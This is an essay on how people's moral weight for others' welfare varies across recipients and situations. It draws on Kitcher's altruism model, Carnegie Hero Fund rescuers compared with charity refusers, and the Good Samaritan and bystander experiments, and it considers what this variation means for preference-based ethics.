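# How much people's concern for others varies between situations, and what this means for ethics built on preferences

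## What a moral weight is and how it could be inconsistent

People sometimes go into a river or a burning house to save a stranger. They also ignore charity appeals when a sum they would hardly miss could save a life elsewhere, and the same person could do both. If each choice measures how much a stranger's life matters to the person choosing, the two measurements are very different.

Economists, psychologists and philosophers have all tried to measure concern for others, usually as a ratio. A person's *moral weight* for somebody else, written w, is how much a gain or loss to that other person counts in her choices, relative to the same gain or loss to herself. At w = 0 the other person does not count at all, and at w = 1 the two count equally. Somebody with w = 0.5 would give up anything worth less than 5 to herself to bring the other person something worth 10. Weights can also be negative,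 in which case she would give something up to make the other person worse off. The open question is whether one stable set of weights could explain people's choices. If none could, ethical theories that start from people's preferences have a problem.

### Kitcher's model

The ratio comes out of a simple formula that the philosopher Philip Kitcher (2010), in *Varieties of Altruism*, uses to describe altruists. Take an outcome that would be worth x to a person with only herself to think about, and that is worth y to somebody else. An altruist values the outcome at

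θx + (1 − θ)y,

where θ (theta), a number between 0 and 1, is the share of her concern that she keeps for herself. Dividing the whole expression by θ leaves the ranking of outcomes as it was and turns the formula into x + wy, with w = (1 − θ)/θ. So θ = 1 means w = 0, θ = 0.5 means w = 1, and below 0.5 the other person counts for more than she does herself.

In Kitcher's example, a woman decides how much of her pizza to share with a companion. Eating all of it is worth 10 to her and 0 to the companion, for a weighted total of 10θ. Giving away a quarter is worth 9 to her and 1 to the companion, for a total of 9θ + (1 − θ), or 8θ + 1. An even split is worth 7 to each of them, for a total of 7θ + 7(1 − θ), which is 7 for any θ.

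| θ | w | Eat it all | Give a quarter | Share evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 9 | 8.2 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 7 | 6.6 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 2.33 | 3 | 3.4 | 7 |

Sharing evenly is better than eating everything when 7 is more than 10θ, which means that θ is below 0.7 and w is above about 0.43. (The threshold for w is 3/7 because the owner loses 3 by sharing and the companion gains 7.) Giving a quarter is never the best option. It is better than eating everything only when θ is below 0.5, and by then the even split is much better than both. As a result, an owner with θ = 0.71 keeps the whole pizza and an owner with θ = 0.69 gives away half, even though their weights are almost the same.

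A single choice therefore narrows w only to a range. This range, the *implied weight*, contains every value of w that would make the choice rational, given some assumptions about costs and beliefs. Qi, Vul and Powell (2025), in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios* (the psychologists' name for w), give the example of Alice, who can take $5 for herself or let Bob have $10. If she takes the money, her weight for Bob is below 0.5, assuming a dollar benefits them equally. If she also shares her pizza evenly with Bob, she seems more generous with food than with money. But two choices conflict only if their ranges don't overlap, and any weight between 0.43 and 0.5 explains both of hers.

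Kitcher says that most altruists have no single θ across occasions, so he describes a person by an *altruism profile* with five factors. Intensity is how much weight she gives to others when she responds to them at all. Range is the set of people she responds to, and scope is the set of circumstances in which she does so. Discernment is how well she sees what her actions will do to other people, and empathetic skill is how well she grasps what they want. These last two are not weights, and they make w harder to infer from behaviour. A pizza owner who fails to notice that her companion is hungry will eat the whole pizza even with w = 1.

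A weight in this sense also differs from a motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* places Kitcher in what it calls the standard account, on which an altruist wants another person's well-being for its own sake. A weight that researchers infer from choices doesn't isolate that desire. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio sums up everything that moves a person to help or harm, including social norms and reputation as well as direct concern. If someone gives because her colleagues are watching, her w will fall when they leave the room, though what she wants for its own sake may not have changed.

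### Three ways a weight can vary

The most familiar variation is between recipients. An online essay, *Moral Mountains*, uses the example of a request for help with moving house. The author counts a beloved brother one-to-one with himself (w = 1), a cousin at four-to-one (0.25), a fairly good friend at ten-to-one (0.1) and a coworker at a hundred-to-one (0.01). If the help is worth 10 units to whoever is moving, it is worth giving only if the author loses less than 10 units by helping his brother, 2.5 for his cousin, 1 for the friend or 0.1 for the coworker.

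Those numbers are invented, but real people do show such differences. In *Cognitive foundations for helping and harming others* (2023), Delton, Jaeggi and colleagues asked 167 students in California and 131 in Buenos Aires to make sixty hypothetical choices about a close friend and the same sixty about an acquaintance. A typical choice was between keeping $64 and letting the friend have $75. The Californians gave friends an average weight of 0.62 and acquaintances 0.34, while the Argentines gave them 0.75 and 0.50. Among 73 Shuar, an Indigenous people of the Ecuadorian Amazon, the average was about 0.45 for friends, acquaintances and siblings alike.

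The weight given to the same person can also vary between situations, depending on the stakes, whether somebody is watching, or how the request is made. Delton and colleagues expect this because, on their theory, the mind works out a separate ratio for a particular person at a particular moment. You might do more for your brother when your parents can see you, or when his life is in danger.

Finally, a weight can vary between repetitions of the same choice. The Delton study also offers some indirect evidence on this. Its sixty choices came in six series of ten. Within a series the friend's sum stayed fixed and the student's own sum changed, so a student with a steady weight should switch from keeping to giving at most once. Students did so in 83–88% of series in California and about 69% in Argentina, compared with 1.1% for random answers. The Shuar faced fifteen choices in a series and met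 the same standard in 25–41% of cases, compared with 0.05% for random answers. Scrambling the order of the questions made little difference to the students' results. This is good evidence that people can hold a weight steady for the length of a task. But each participant answered in only one format, with imaginary money, and someone who is consistent within a questionnaire could still choose differently next week or outside the questionnaire.

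### Which variation is inconsistent

A weight is *context-sensitive* if it differs between situations, whether or not there is a good reason for the difference. It is also *inconsistent* if nothing that the person regards as morally relevant has changed between those situations.

A parent can care more for her own child without being inconsistent in this sense. A mother with w = 1 for her daughter and w = 0.05 for a stranger's daughter is following a single rule. She can state it, expects other parents to follow it, and will apply it again tomorrow. An impartial moralist may think the rule is wrong, but that is an objection to its content. She would be inconsistent if her weight for the stranger's daughter went up because an appeal for help came in a blue envelope, even though she agreed that the envelope was irrelevant.

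Inconsistency is clearest when a person's answers vary between repetitions of the same choice, because the repetitions are designed so that nothing relevant differs. Even then there may be an innocent explanation, since the person may have learned something in the meantime, already given, or ticked the wrong box. Differences between situations are harder to judge because it is often unclear whether what changed matters.

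Choices alone cannot show whether a person is being inconsistent. One of economists' formal tests of consistency requires that whatever a person picks from a large menu, she also picks from a smaller menu that still contains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a dinner guest, Erna, who takes an apple when the options are an apple, an orange or nothing, and takes nothing when the options are the apple or nothing. She fails the test, but her choices are sensible, because in the second case the apple is the last piece of fruit in the basket and she is too polite to take it. Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can judge a set of choices consistent or inconsistent without considering something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Similarly, a rescuer might say that being the only person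 on the river bank changed what she was obliged to do.

This defence goes too far if every detail of a situation may count as relevant, because then no pattern of choices could be inconsistent. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, notes that describing the options more finely can explain away various supposed violations, and with enough ingenuity one could presumably explain away all of them. We can limit this somewhat by counting a difference as relevant only if the person would stand by it when shown her two choices side by side. This test is imperfect, since people can come up with a reason on the spot for almost anything they have done, but it does allow a person to find that she has been inconsistent by her own standards.

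### Revealed preference and preference-based ethics

A *revealed preference* is a preference that an observer infers from what someone chooses rather than from what she says. In the simplest version, if she picks X when she could have picked Y, she reveals that she finds X at least as good as Y. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference this way and leaving out mental states altogether, but most economists have not gone that far. One reason is that choices also depend on beliefs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. What someone's choice of degree reveals depends on what she expects the degree to lead to. Similarly, a person who throws away a charity's appeal because she thinks charities waste their money has revealed a belief about charities and possibly nothing about w.

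*Preference-based ethics* is any view on which what is good or right depends on satisfying people's preferences. Few philosophers would count every preference a person has. Fumagalli distinguishes theories of welfare based on actual preferences, informed preferences (formed with accurate information and considered judgement), and ideal preferences (those the person would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought). John Harsanyi's utilitarian theory, for example, uses the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts and were in the best state of mind for choosing rationally. Informed and ideal theories also require preferences to be consistent to some degree.

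Unstable weights would be a problem for all of these views, though more for some than for others. Suppose a woman's choices give strangers a weight of 0.5 on Monday and 0.05 on Tuesday, and she can't name any difference between the two days that she considers relevant. On Monday she prefers a world in which her taxes rise by $100 and a stranger gains the equivalent of $1,000, because the stranger's gain counts for $500 with her. On Tuesday it counts for only $50, so she doesn't. A theory that accepts her actual preferences without correcting them would have to satisfy both, which is impossible.

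Idealising would help if reflection led her to settle on one weight, but it might not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there seems to be no easy way to determine anyone's ideal preferences. It also reports a more awkward view from psychology, on which people construct their overall preferences when someone asks, so the framing of the question affects the answer. Robert Nozick held a similar view about reasons in general: "Reasons do not come with previously assigned weights". If that is true of concern for others, a theorist who "corrects" the woman's two answers is choosing a weight for her rather than recovering one she already had.

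This does not by itself refute preference-based ethics. Satisfying partly inconsistent preferences can still be good for a person under the informed-preference theories that Fumagalli defends. How serious the problem is depends on how much the weights vary and why.

### What a single number can do

A single number can't capture how altruistic someone is. *Moral Mountains* tentatively suggests adding up all the weights a person assigns and calling the total her altruism. By that measure, someone who gives ten relatives a weight of 1 and everybody else 0 scores 10. Someone who gives each of eight billion people a weight of one hundred-thousandth scores 80,000, even though she would not pay two dollars to bring any one of them $100,000. Which of the two is more altruistic seems to depend on what one wants to know. Kitcher's profile, with its five separate factors, also implies that one number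 isn't enough.

The weight a person gives one recipient in one choice is a more modest quantity, and researchers can measure it. Qi and colleagues built a slider on which the participant's own payoff changes by −as² and the other person's by 2as, where s is the slider's position and a is a constant that sets the scale. Somebody with weight w then values position s at −as² + 2aws, which equals −a(s − w)² + aw². This is largest at s = w, so the position she chooses is her weight. In their experiments, a single answer was highly reliable, agreed well with other measures of social motivation, and correlated with an altruistic decision that had real consequences.

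A moral weight puts very different choices on one scale, though it is not much of a guide to a person's character. A rescue, a donation and a divided sum of money each imply some range for w, so anyone who claims that a person's concern for others has shifted can say what it shifted from and to.

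## Strangers who risk their lives for strangers

On 2 January 2007, Cameron Hollopeter, a 20-year-old film student, had a seizure in a New York subway station and fell onto the track. A train about 200 feet away was travelling at about 15 miles an hour, so it would reach him in roughly nine seconds, or slightly more with braking. Wesley Autrey, a 50-year-old construction worker who had never met him, jumped down from the platform. According to the Carnegie Hero Fund, Autrey tried repeatedly to move Hollopeter back to the platform, then pushed him into the trough between the rails and lay on top of him. The first car passed over both men and the second stopped above them. Autrey's daughters, aged 4 and 6, were watching, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Wesley Autrey the subway hero*. Autrey went to work after rescue workers freed the two men.

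Autrey has a medal from the Carnegie Hero Fund, a Pittsburgh foundation that honours civilians in the United States and Canada who risk their lives for others. The Fund's *Award Consideration Process* requires that a rescuer knowingly and voluntarily risk death or serious injury "to an extraordinary degree". The Fund honoured 10,581 people between 1904 and June 2026, according to 610 CKTB's *Hamilton teen who saved homeless man from tent fire awarded Carnegie Medal* (2026). Psychologists who want to know how people make such decisions have studied these medallists, since they cannot put volunteers in mortal danger.

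### Whether rescuers think first

Rand and Epstein (2014), in *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*, looked for press interviews with everyone who received the medal between December 1998 and June 2012. They found 51 people who had explained their decision, and kept only that part of each interview. Christine Marty, a 21-year-old student who rescued a 69-year-old from a car in a flash flood, said, "I'm thankful I was able to act and not think about it."

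People recruited online then rated the statements from 1 (intuitive and fast) to 7 (reasoned and slow). They also rated 50 control statements from an earlier study, whose participants had described a time when either intuition or careful reasoning served them well. The medallists' statements averaged 2.61, the intuitive controls 2.84 and the deliberative controls 6.23. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. A word-counting program gave a similar result. It found language about restraint or inhibition in 13.5% of the medallists' statements, 8% of the intuitive controls and 40% of the deliberative controls.

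To check whether the medallists simply had no time to think, Rand and Epstein asked another 106 people to read descriptions of the rescues and estimate how long each rescuer had before it was too late. In 36 of the 51 cases, the median estimate was at least a minute. The statements from those cases were still rated far more intuitive than the deliberative controls, and the estimated time did not predict the ratings. This weakens the explanation that the rescuers had no time to think, although someone reading a summary at a computer can notice a spare minute more easily than a rescuer during an emergency.

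A more serious worry is that all of this is testimony after the event. Rand and Epstein acknowledge that some medallists may have been readier than others to give interviews, that journalists chose what to print, and that people may misremember or misdescribe their thoughts. A modest person might also tell a reporter "I didn't think" when they had. Accounts can also change over time. A month after the 2019 London Bridge attack, Darryn Frost, who had held off the attacker with a narwhal tusk, said that he and others had reacted to noise from the floor below. When Karcher interviewed him in 2020 and 2023 for *Situational awareness and situational heroism* (2024), he rarely mentioned sound and talked about what he had seen over the banister.

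Some rescuers do report deliberating. The Carnegie Hero Fund (2026) quotes the medallist Brandon Bair calling his rescue "a conscious decision". There is good evidence that most medallists describe their choice as intuitive, but weaker evidence that the choice was intuitive.

Rand and Epstein explain the pattern with the social heuristics hypothesis. Helping usually benefits the helper in everyday life, because friends and colleagues return the favour. It therefore becomes automatic, and people carry the habit into a flood or a fire, where it may kill them. If so, a rescuer might show more concern than she would after a moment's thought. That doesn't seem true of Henry Naumann, a crossing watchman in Indiana. In 1924 he pushed a woman out of the path of a train, which struck his heel. In 1927 he did the same for another woman, and a train hit him again. Hardly anyone gets a second opportunity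 for such a rescue, and only six people, including Naumann, have received the medal twice, according to the Carnegie Hero Fund. Two of the six died in their second rescue.

### What a rescue and a refusal imply

Even a rescuer who calculates nothing makes a choice, and the choice implies a range for w. Suppose she accepts a chance p of dying in order to raise the victim's chance of survival by q. If a life is worth the same amount, L, to whoever is living it, she expects to lose pL and the victim expects to gain qL. The victim's gain counts for wqL with her. Going in makes sense only if wqL is at least pL, so w must be at least p/q. For someone who accepts a 5% chance of dying to raise the victim's chances by 50 percentage points, w is at least 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. (Autrey's minimum would be higher than p/q, because his death would also have cost his daughters their father.)

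Now suppose someone knows that she could save a stranger's life for c dollars but keeps the money. If she values her own life at V dollars, the stranger's life is worth wV to her. Keeping the money implies that wV is at most c, so w is at most c/V. If c is $5,000 and V is $10 million, w is at most 0.0005, which is 1/200 of the rescuer's minimum.

More recent figures widen the gap. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2021), in estimates updated in November 2025, puts the cost of saving a life at between $3,500 (with vitamin A supplements) and $5,500 (with malaria nets). For V we can use $14.2 million, the value that the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives for analyses with a base year of 2025. This value reflects how people trade money against small risks of death, not the sum for which they would agree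 to die. Someone who would pay $1,420 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death values her life at $14.2 million in this sense.

With these numbers, the refuser's weight is at most 0.00039 if the charity distributes nets and 0.00025 if it distributes vitamin A. The rescuer's minimum is roughly 260 to 400 times as high. Someone with a steady weight of 0.1 would value a stranger's life at $1.42 million and would gladly pay $5,500 to save one.

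### How much the assumptions matter

The 5% risk is invented, but the share of medallists who die can't replace it as p, because the Carnegie Hero Fund selects for danger. Its rules, as CBS News reproduced them, even exclude people who rescue their immediate family, unless the rescuer dies or is severely injured. *Psychopathy to Altruism* (Sonne and Gash, 2018) reports that 12 of the 94 people who received the medal in 2016 died. The Fund's *Year in Review* gives 15 of 69 for 2025, and its *Moral, mortal choices as defining heroism* gives 20% for the medal in general. Suppose 1,000 people go into rivers after strangers and ten of them drown. If the Fund honours those ten and the forty who came closest to drowning, 20% of its medallists have died, although the risk was 1%. A 1% risk would put the rescuer's minimum at 0.02, which is still about 50 times the refuser's maximum.

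The implied weight depends on the risk that the rescuer thought she was taking. Strickler's *Subway hero saves stranger* quotes Autrey as saying that he "believed" and "hoped" that the train had enough clearance. If he had been certain, lying down under it would have implied very little about w. But he also told reporters that struggling with Hollopeter might "end up getting us both killed", according to the Mail & Guardian's *‘Angel’ rescues teenager between subway rails* (2007). Kermit Kubitz, one of the medallists in the study by Rand and Epstein, confronted a man who had just stabbed a girl in a bakery, and remembered realising that the man could kill him too. To bring the rescuer's minimum down to 0.00039, p would have to be about 1 in 5,000, and it is hard to believe that Kubitz thought his risk of dying was that low.

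Rescuers also receive rewards. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Hero of Harlem’ is honored after subway rescue* (2007) reported that Autrey received New York's highest civic award, $10,000 from Donald Trump and a trip to Disney World. A year later, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A subway hero's year of living famously*, he was driving to work in a donated car, with free parking and insurance. But a 5% chance of losing a life worth $14.2 million is equivalent to a loss of $710,000. If a rescuer expected rewards worth $100,000, her minimum weight would fall only from 0.1 to 0.086, and closing the gap would take more than $700,000. The Carnegie Hero Fund paid out $1,067,540 in 2025, which would be about $15,500 for each of that year's medallists if they had received all of it. People may value admiration, or being spared the shame of having stood by, more than money, but nobody knows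 how much more. However, since w includes any concern for reputation, a rescuer who wants praise can still have a high w.

The refuser may doubt, with some reason, that her money would save anyone. The campaign Nothing But Nets has told donors that a $10 net can save a life, a claim that GiveWell (2017) does not accept. GiveWell describes its estimates as often highly uncertain, and its figures for a single malaria programme range from about $3,500 per life in Borno, Nigeria, to $6,500 in Togo. If she thinks that $5,500 has only a one-in-ten chance of saving a life, she could have a weight of up to 0.0039. For her weight to reach 0.1, she would have to put the chance at about 1 in 260. If she has never heard any of these figures, she hasn't knowingly refused anything, so the calculation doesn't apply to her.

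The table gives the bounds under several assumptions. One is a lower V, because people with less money usually pay less to reduce a risk.

| Assumptions | Rescuer: w at least | Refuser: w at most |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.05, q = 0.5, c = $5,500, V = $14.2 million | 0.1 | 0.00039 |
| Rescuer thinks p is 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00039 |
| Rescuer thinks p is 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.00039 |
| Refuser thinks the gift has a one-in-ten chance of saving a life | 0.1 | 0.0039 |
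| Refuser values her own life at $1 million | 0.1 | 0.0055 |
| Rescuer thinks p is 0.001 and refuser thinks the gift has a one-in-ten chance | 0.002 | 0.0039 |

No single change closes the gap, but the two changes in the last row together do. A person who thought the river fairly safe and the charity fairly useless could go into the river and still throw away the charity's appeal, with any weight between 0.002 and 0.0039. That plausibly describes many ordinary rescues, but it fits Carnegie medallists less well, at least those who saw how much danger they were in.

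There is also a difference that doesn't depend on anybody's being mistaken. A rescue is over in minutes, whereas more than four million young children die in poorer countries every year, most of them from preventable causes, according to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*. Someone with w = 0.1 who gave $5,500 would have the same reason to give again the next day. She would have to continue until money was so scarce that she valued her own life at only $55,000. A person could look at her two choices side by side and stand by this distinction, so it may be a case of context sensitivity without inconsistency. But it is a reason to stop giving at some point, and she has refused the first $5,500. (Peter Singer's argument about a child drowning in a pond runs into the same difficulty.)

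### Whether rescuers are different people

So far the comparison has been between a rescuer and a refuser, who are usually different people. Perhaps Autrey gives strangers a high weight in every situation and most other people give them a low one, which would fit the fact that many people who witness an emergency do nothing. Each person's weight could then be stable, and the factor of 260 would only measure how much people differ from one another.

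*Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* (Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence for this reply. The researchers recruited 347 people who had made a rare sacrifice for others: 132 who had given a kidney to a stranger, 68 who had given one to a particular person, 55 bone marrow or stem cell donors, 53 humanitarian aid workers, 27 Carnegie medallists and 12 liver donors. They compared them with 207 people from the local community who had done none of these things. All the participants answered questionnaires on personality, empathy, risk-taking and psychopathy.

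The clearest difference was in honesty-humility, a personality trait that covers unwillingness to exploit others for personal gain. Every group except the liver donors scored higher on it than the controls. Four groups, including the medallists, also scored lower on personal distress, the tendency to become upset on one's own account in an emergency. The altruists did not stand out consistently in empathy, agreeableness or boldness. They were older than the controls and fewer of them had degrees, but adjusting for age and education changed the results little. Rhoads and colleagues also compared the altruists with samples from a database of 347,192 people who had taken the same personality test, and honesty-humility was again the trait that set them apart.

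For a subset of 217 altruists and 58 controls, the researchers also measured something close to w. Participants imagined a list of the hundred people closest to them, from a best friend or relative at number 1 to somebody they would barely recognise at number 100. They then made choices such as keeping $155, or keeping $75 and giving $75 to person number 10. Someone who will give up v dollars for the other person to have $75 has a weight of v/75. Typically v falls with social distance N according to the formula

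v = V₀/(1 + kN),

where V₀ is the starting amount (unrelated to the V above) and k is the rate at which generosity declines. Take V₀ = $80 and k = 0.05 as an illustration. The weight is then about 1.02 for person number 1 and 0.18 for person number 100. If k is a quarter as large, the first weight hardly changes, at 1.05, but the second rises to 0.47.

The next table shows Rhoads and colleagues' results converted to ratios, where 1 means the same rate of decline as the controls.

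| Group | People in the task | k relative to controls | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver donors | 11 | 0.15 | 0.03–0.68 |
| Kidney donors (to a stranger) | 58 | 0.26 | 0.11–0.65 |
| Aid workers | 41 | 0.31 | 0.12–0.80 |
| Kidney donors (to a particular person) | 57 | 0.38 | 0.16–0.90 |
| Heroic rescuers | 14 | 0.49 | 0.11–2.09 |
| Marrow donors | 36 | 0.53 | 0.20–1.41 |

This is decent evidence that people differ in how much they care about people distant from them, and that kidney donors care more than most. However, the money was imaginary, and because the tests came after the donations, giving a kidney may have changed how donors answer. Rhoads and colleagues doubt that it did, partly because the altruists' traits did not match what the public expects of altruists, so the altruists were probably not living up to a stereotype.

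The evidence is thinnest for rescuers. Only 14 of them did the task, and their generosity may have declined at anywhere from a ninth of the controls' rate to twice the controls' rate. Their low personal distress might also explain the rescues without any difference in w, since someone who stays calm can act when others with the same concern freeze. Kidney donors largely select themselves, because a healthy adult can volunteer at any time, whereas someone can rescue a person from a subway track only if they happen to be on the platform. About one person in five million receives the medal in a given year, but we can infer little from this about how many people would attempt a rescue if they had the chance.

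Rhoads and colleagues conclude that such acts are signs of "globally unselfish traits and values". But stable differences between people are compatible with large changes within each person. If a kidney donor's weight for strangers is always four times her neighbour's, both weights could still rise a hundredfold when somebody falls in front of a train. There are hints that weights change in this way among both extraordinary altruists and ordinary people. Rhoads and colleagues note that, in earlier work, extraordinary altruists did not differ from controls in social value orientation, a standard measure of how people divide money between themselves and someone else. The Californian students in the study by Delton and colleagues, who were not selected for heroism, gave acquaintances an average weight of 0.34. That is almost 900 times the refuser's maximum, though acquaintances are not strangers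 and this money was imaginary too.

Individual cases are suggestive but hard to interpret. Steve Gallant was serving a life sentence for murder, and was out of prison with permission, when he helped to stop the London Bridge attacker. Karcher calls cases like his "situational heroism", in which people act heroically in a particular situation without being heroes in general. But Gallant had begun his sentence fourteen years earlier, in 2005, and may have changed since then. A better test would be how much rescuers give when a charity writes to them, but neither Rand and Epstein nor Rhoads and colleagues report what their medallists gave.

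## Passers-by in an emergency

Rescuers and refusers differ in who they are as well as in the situations they face. An experimenter can separate these influences by assigning people to situations at random, so that the groups differ only by chance in how much they care about others. Psychologists did this in two famous experiments, in which they staged an emergency and varied a detail that had nothing to do with how badly the victim needed help.

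### Students in a hurry

In the parable of the Good Samaritan, a priest and a Levite walk past a man whom robbers have left half dead, and a Samaritan stops to help him. Darley and Batson (1973) staged a similar scene at Princeton Theological Seminary for *From Jerusalem to Jericho*. Forty-seven students took part over three days in December 1970. The results cover 40 of them, because the researchers excluded four who had become suspicious and three whose sessions had gone wrong.

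Each student read either the parable or a short text about jobs for seminary graduates, and learned that he would record a talk about it in the building next door. An assistant then told him that he was late and had better hurry, that the people next door were ready for him, or that he had a few minutes to spare. On the way, the student passed a man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned. The man was working with the experimenters and scored each student from 0 (didn't notice that the man might need help) to 5 (refused to leave him). A student who walked on but told someone next door about the man scored 2, and Darley and Batson counted any score of 2 or more as help.

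| Hurry | Students who helped |
|---|---|
| Low | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Intermediate | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| High | 1 of 10 (10%) |

Darley and Batson give the percentages, and the group sizes follow from the average scores they report. The middle group is so large because of an error in the random assignment. The study's famous 10% is therefore one student out of ten. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost 0 to 45%, and the interval for the 63% runs from 24% to 91%. If hurry made no difference, chance would produce a split this uneven between the low-hurry and high-hurry groups about 4% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that hurrying made students less likely to help, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

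The subject of the talk seems to have mattered less. Ten of the 19 students who were going to speak about the Good Samaritan helped (53%), compared with 6 of the 21 who were going to speak about jobs (29%). The difference was not statistically significant, and Darley and Batson conclude that thinking about the parable "did not increase helping behavior". That conclusion is too strong, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 6 percentage points fewer helpers to 54 points more, so the parable may have had no effect or a very large one. Darley and Batson also report that several students stepped over the man on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan, but only four of the 40 were both in a great hurry and preparing to speak about the parable.

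### More witnesses and less help from each

The fatal stabbing of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 prompted the other experiment. The New York Times reported that 38 people had watched the attack for more than half an hour without helping or calling the police. Manning, Levine and Collins (2007) challenge that story in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, but distinguish it from the research it inspired.

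Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suspected that the number of witnesses partly explained why people fail to help. They recruited 72 students at New York University, 59 of them women, to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. Each student sat alone in a room, and the other voices were recordings. The first speaker mentioned with embarrassment that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he began to stammer, choked, begged for help and said that he was going to die. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what any other listener was doing.

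The researchers varied how many other people each student believed were listening. In the main comparison, the share of students who went for help before the victim's microphone cut out fell from 85% to 31% when more people seemed to be listening. The last column of the table gives the victim's chance of getting help from at least one witness by then.

| Witnesses, including the student | Students tested | Went for help before the cut-off | Average time taken | Victim's chance of help |
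|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 85% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

Darley and Latané give the formula behind that column. If each of n witnesses helps with probability P, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them helps is

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ.

With five witnesses, each has a 69% chance of doing nothing, and the chance that all five do nothing is 0.69⁵, or about 16%. The victim therefore has an 84% chance of being helped, almost the same as with a single witness. If each of the five were slightly more willing to help, he would be better off with the larger group. For example, if each had a 40% chance of helping, his chance of being helped would be 92%, even though each witness would be less than half as likely to help as someone who was alone.

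Students who thought more people were listening were also slower to get help. Within 45 seconds of the start of the seizure, about half of those who believed they were the only witness had gone for help, while nobody in the largest groups had. Everyone who believed they were the only witness eventually went, compared with 62% of those who thought four others were listening.

The formula also assumes that witnesses don't influence one another. That was true over the intercom, but in most emergencies people can see whether others are staying calm. In another experiment, Latané and Darley gradually filled a room with smoke, but somebody reported it in only three of eight groups of three people.

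Outside the laboratory, victims usually seem to get help. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues watched surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated disagreements to serious violence. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm things down, separated the people involved or helped the victim. Earlier studies based on police files gave figures from 11% to 74%, but such files miss much of what bystanders do.

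Help nearly always came, but on average fewer than four of about 16 bystanders intervened, and the rest took no visible action. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds of help by 1.10 (95% interval 1.03 to 1.18). At that rate, ten more bystanders would raise a 90% chance of help to about 96%.

Philpot and colleagues say their study does not test whether a particular bystander is less likely to act in a crowd. Crowd sizes were not randomly assigned. The footage had no sound, so the count leaves out anyone who only shouted. They also counted everyone except the two main antagonists as a bystander, which would include any friends who had come with them. Helping a friend in a fight is little evidence of how much someone cares about strangers.

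### Character and circumstances

Results like these persuaded some philosophers that behaviour depends more on circumstances than on broad character traits such as compassion or honesty. Gilbert Harman argued for this in 1999, as did John Doris in his book *Lack of Character* (2002). According to *Character and Situation* (2017), Doris relied on the seminary study, Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, Philip Zimbardo's prison experiment and studies of how mood affects helping. He concluded that such research does not support "traditional notions of character".

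The reasoning is roughly that a compassionate person should help in most situations that call for it. If running a few minutes late stops most people from helping, and personality tests can't identify the few who help anyway, then few people are compassionate in that sense.

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May found a similar pattern in the 1920s. They gave schoolchildren many tests of conduct, such as opportunities to cheat, and the correlations between individual tests were low. In Darley and Batson's summary, someone who was honest in one situation was not particularly likely to be honest in the next.

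The experiments support the claim that circumstances affect whether people help. In Darley and Batson's study, 63% of the students with time to spare helped, compared with 10% of those who were late. Taken at face value, these percentages imply that at least 53% of the students would have helped with time to spare but not when late, since at most 10% could have helped in both cases. Differences between the students in each group could explain this result only by chance, which is possible in a small sample.

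The evidence that character matters little is weaker. Darley and Batson measured three types of religiosity, none of which predicted whether a student would help (the correlations were between −0.03 and 0.06). But religiosity is not compassion, and with 40 people a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant, so the study would usually miss a modest influence of character. Hurry had a correlation of only −0.37 with helping, which accounts for about 14% of the variation. The rest could be due to character, other features of the situation, or luck. Darley and Latané tried 16 measures of personality and background with slightly more people. Only the size of the community where a student grew up predicted how fast she went for help, and one significant result in 16 could easily be due to chance.

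J. Philippe Rushton and other psychologists had a more general reply, which is that a single test is a poor measure of anybody. A child may cheat on one occasion because the answers happen to be in view, and behave honestly on another because the teacher looks up. Averaging over many tests cancels out much of this luck. If single tests have an average correlation of r with one another, the average of k tests should correlate with the average of k similar tests at

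kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

If the correlation between single tests is 0.2, the correlation between the averages of two sets of tests is 0.56 with five tests in each set, 0.71 with ten and 0.83 with twenty. Low correlations between single acts are therefore compatible with large and lasting differences between people, like those between kidney donors and their neighbours on questionnaires.

Doris can accept this reply, because it doesn't make single acts any easier to predict. It also doesn't settle whether moral weights are stable, since the correlations would be just as high if hurry lowered everyone's weight by the same proportion.

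### What a fixed weight can explain

A student's behaviour may change even if w, the weight the student gives to the man's welfare, does not. Suppose the student loses c by stopping, the man gains b from help if he needs it, and the student thinks the chance that he needs it is s. Stopping makes sense if wsb is at least c, so w must be at least c/(sb). Being in a hurry could change any of these quantities.

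Hurry most obviously changes c, the cost of stopping. If help is worth $100 to the man and stopping costs an unhurried student the equivalent of $2, anyone who gives the man's interests a weight of at least 0.02 should stop. If being late raises the cost to $20, the threshold rises to 0.2. A student with a steady weight of 0.1 would stop in the first case and walk on in the second. The observed percentages could then simply mean that 63% of students had weights above the lower threshold and 10% had weights above the higher one.

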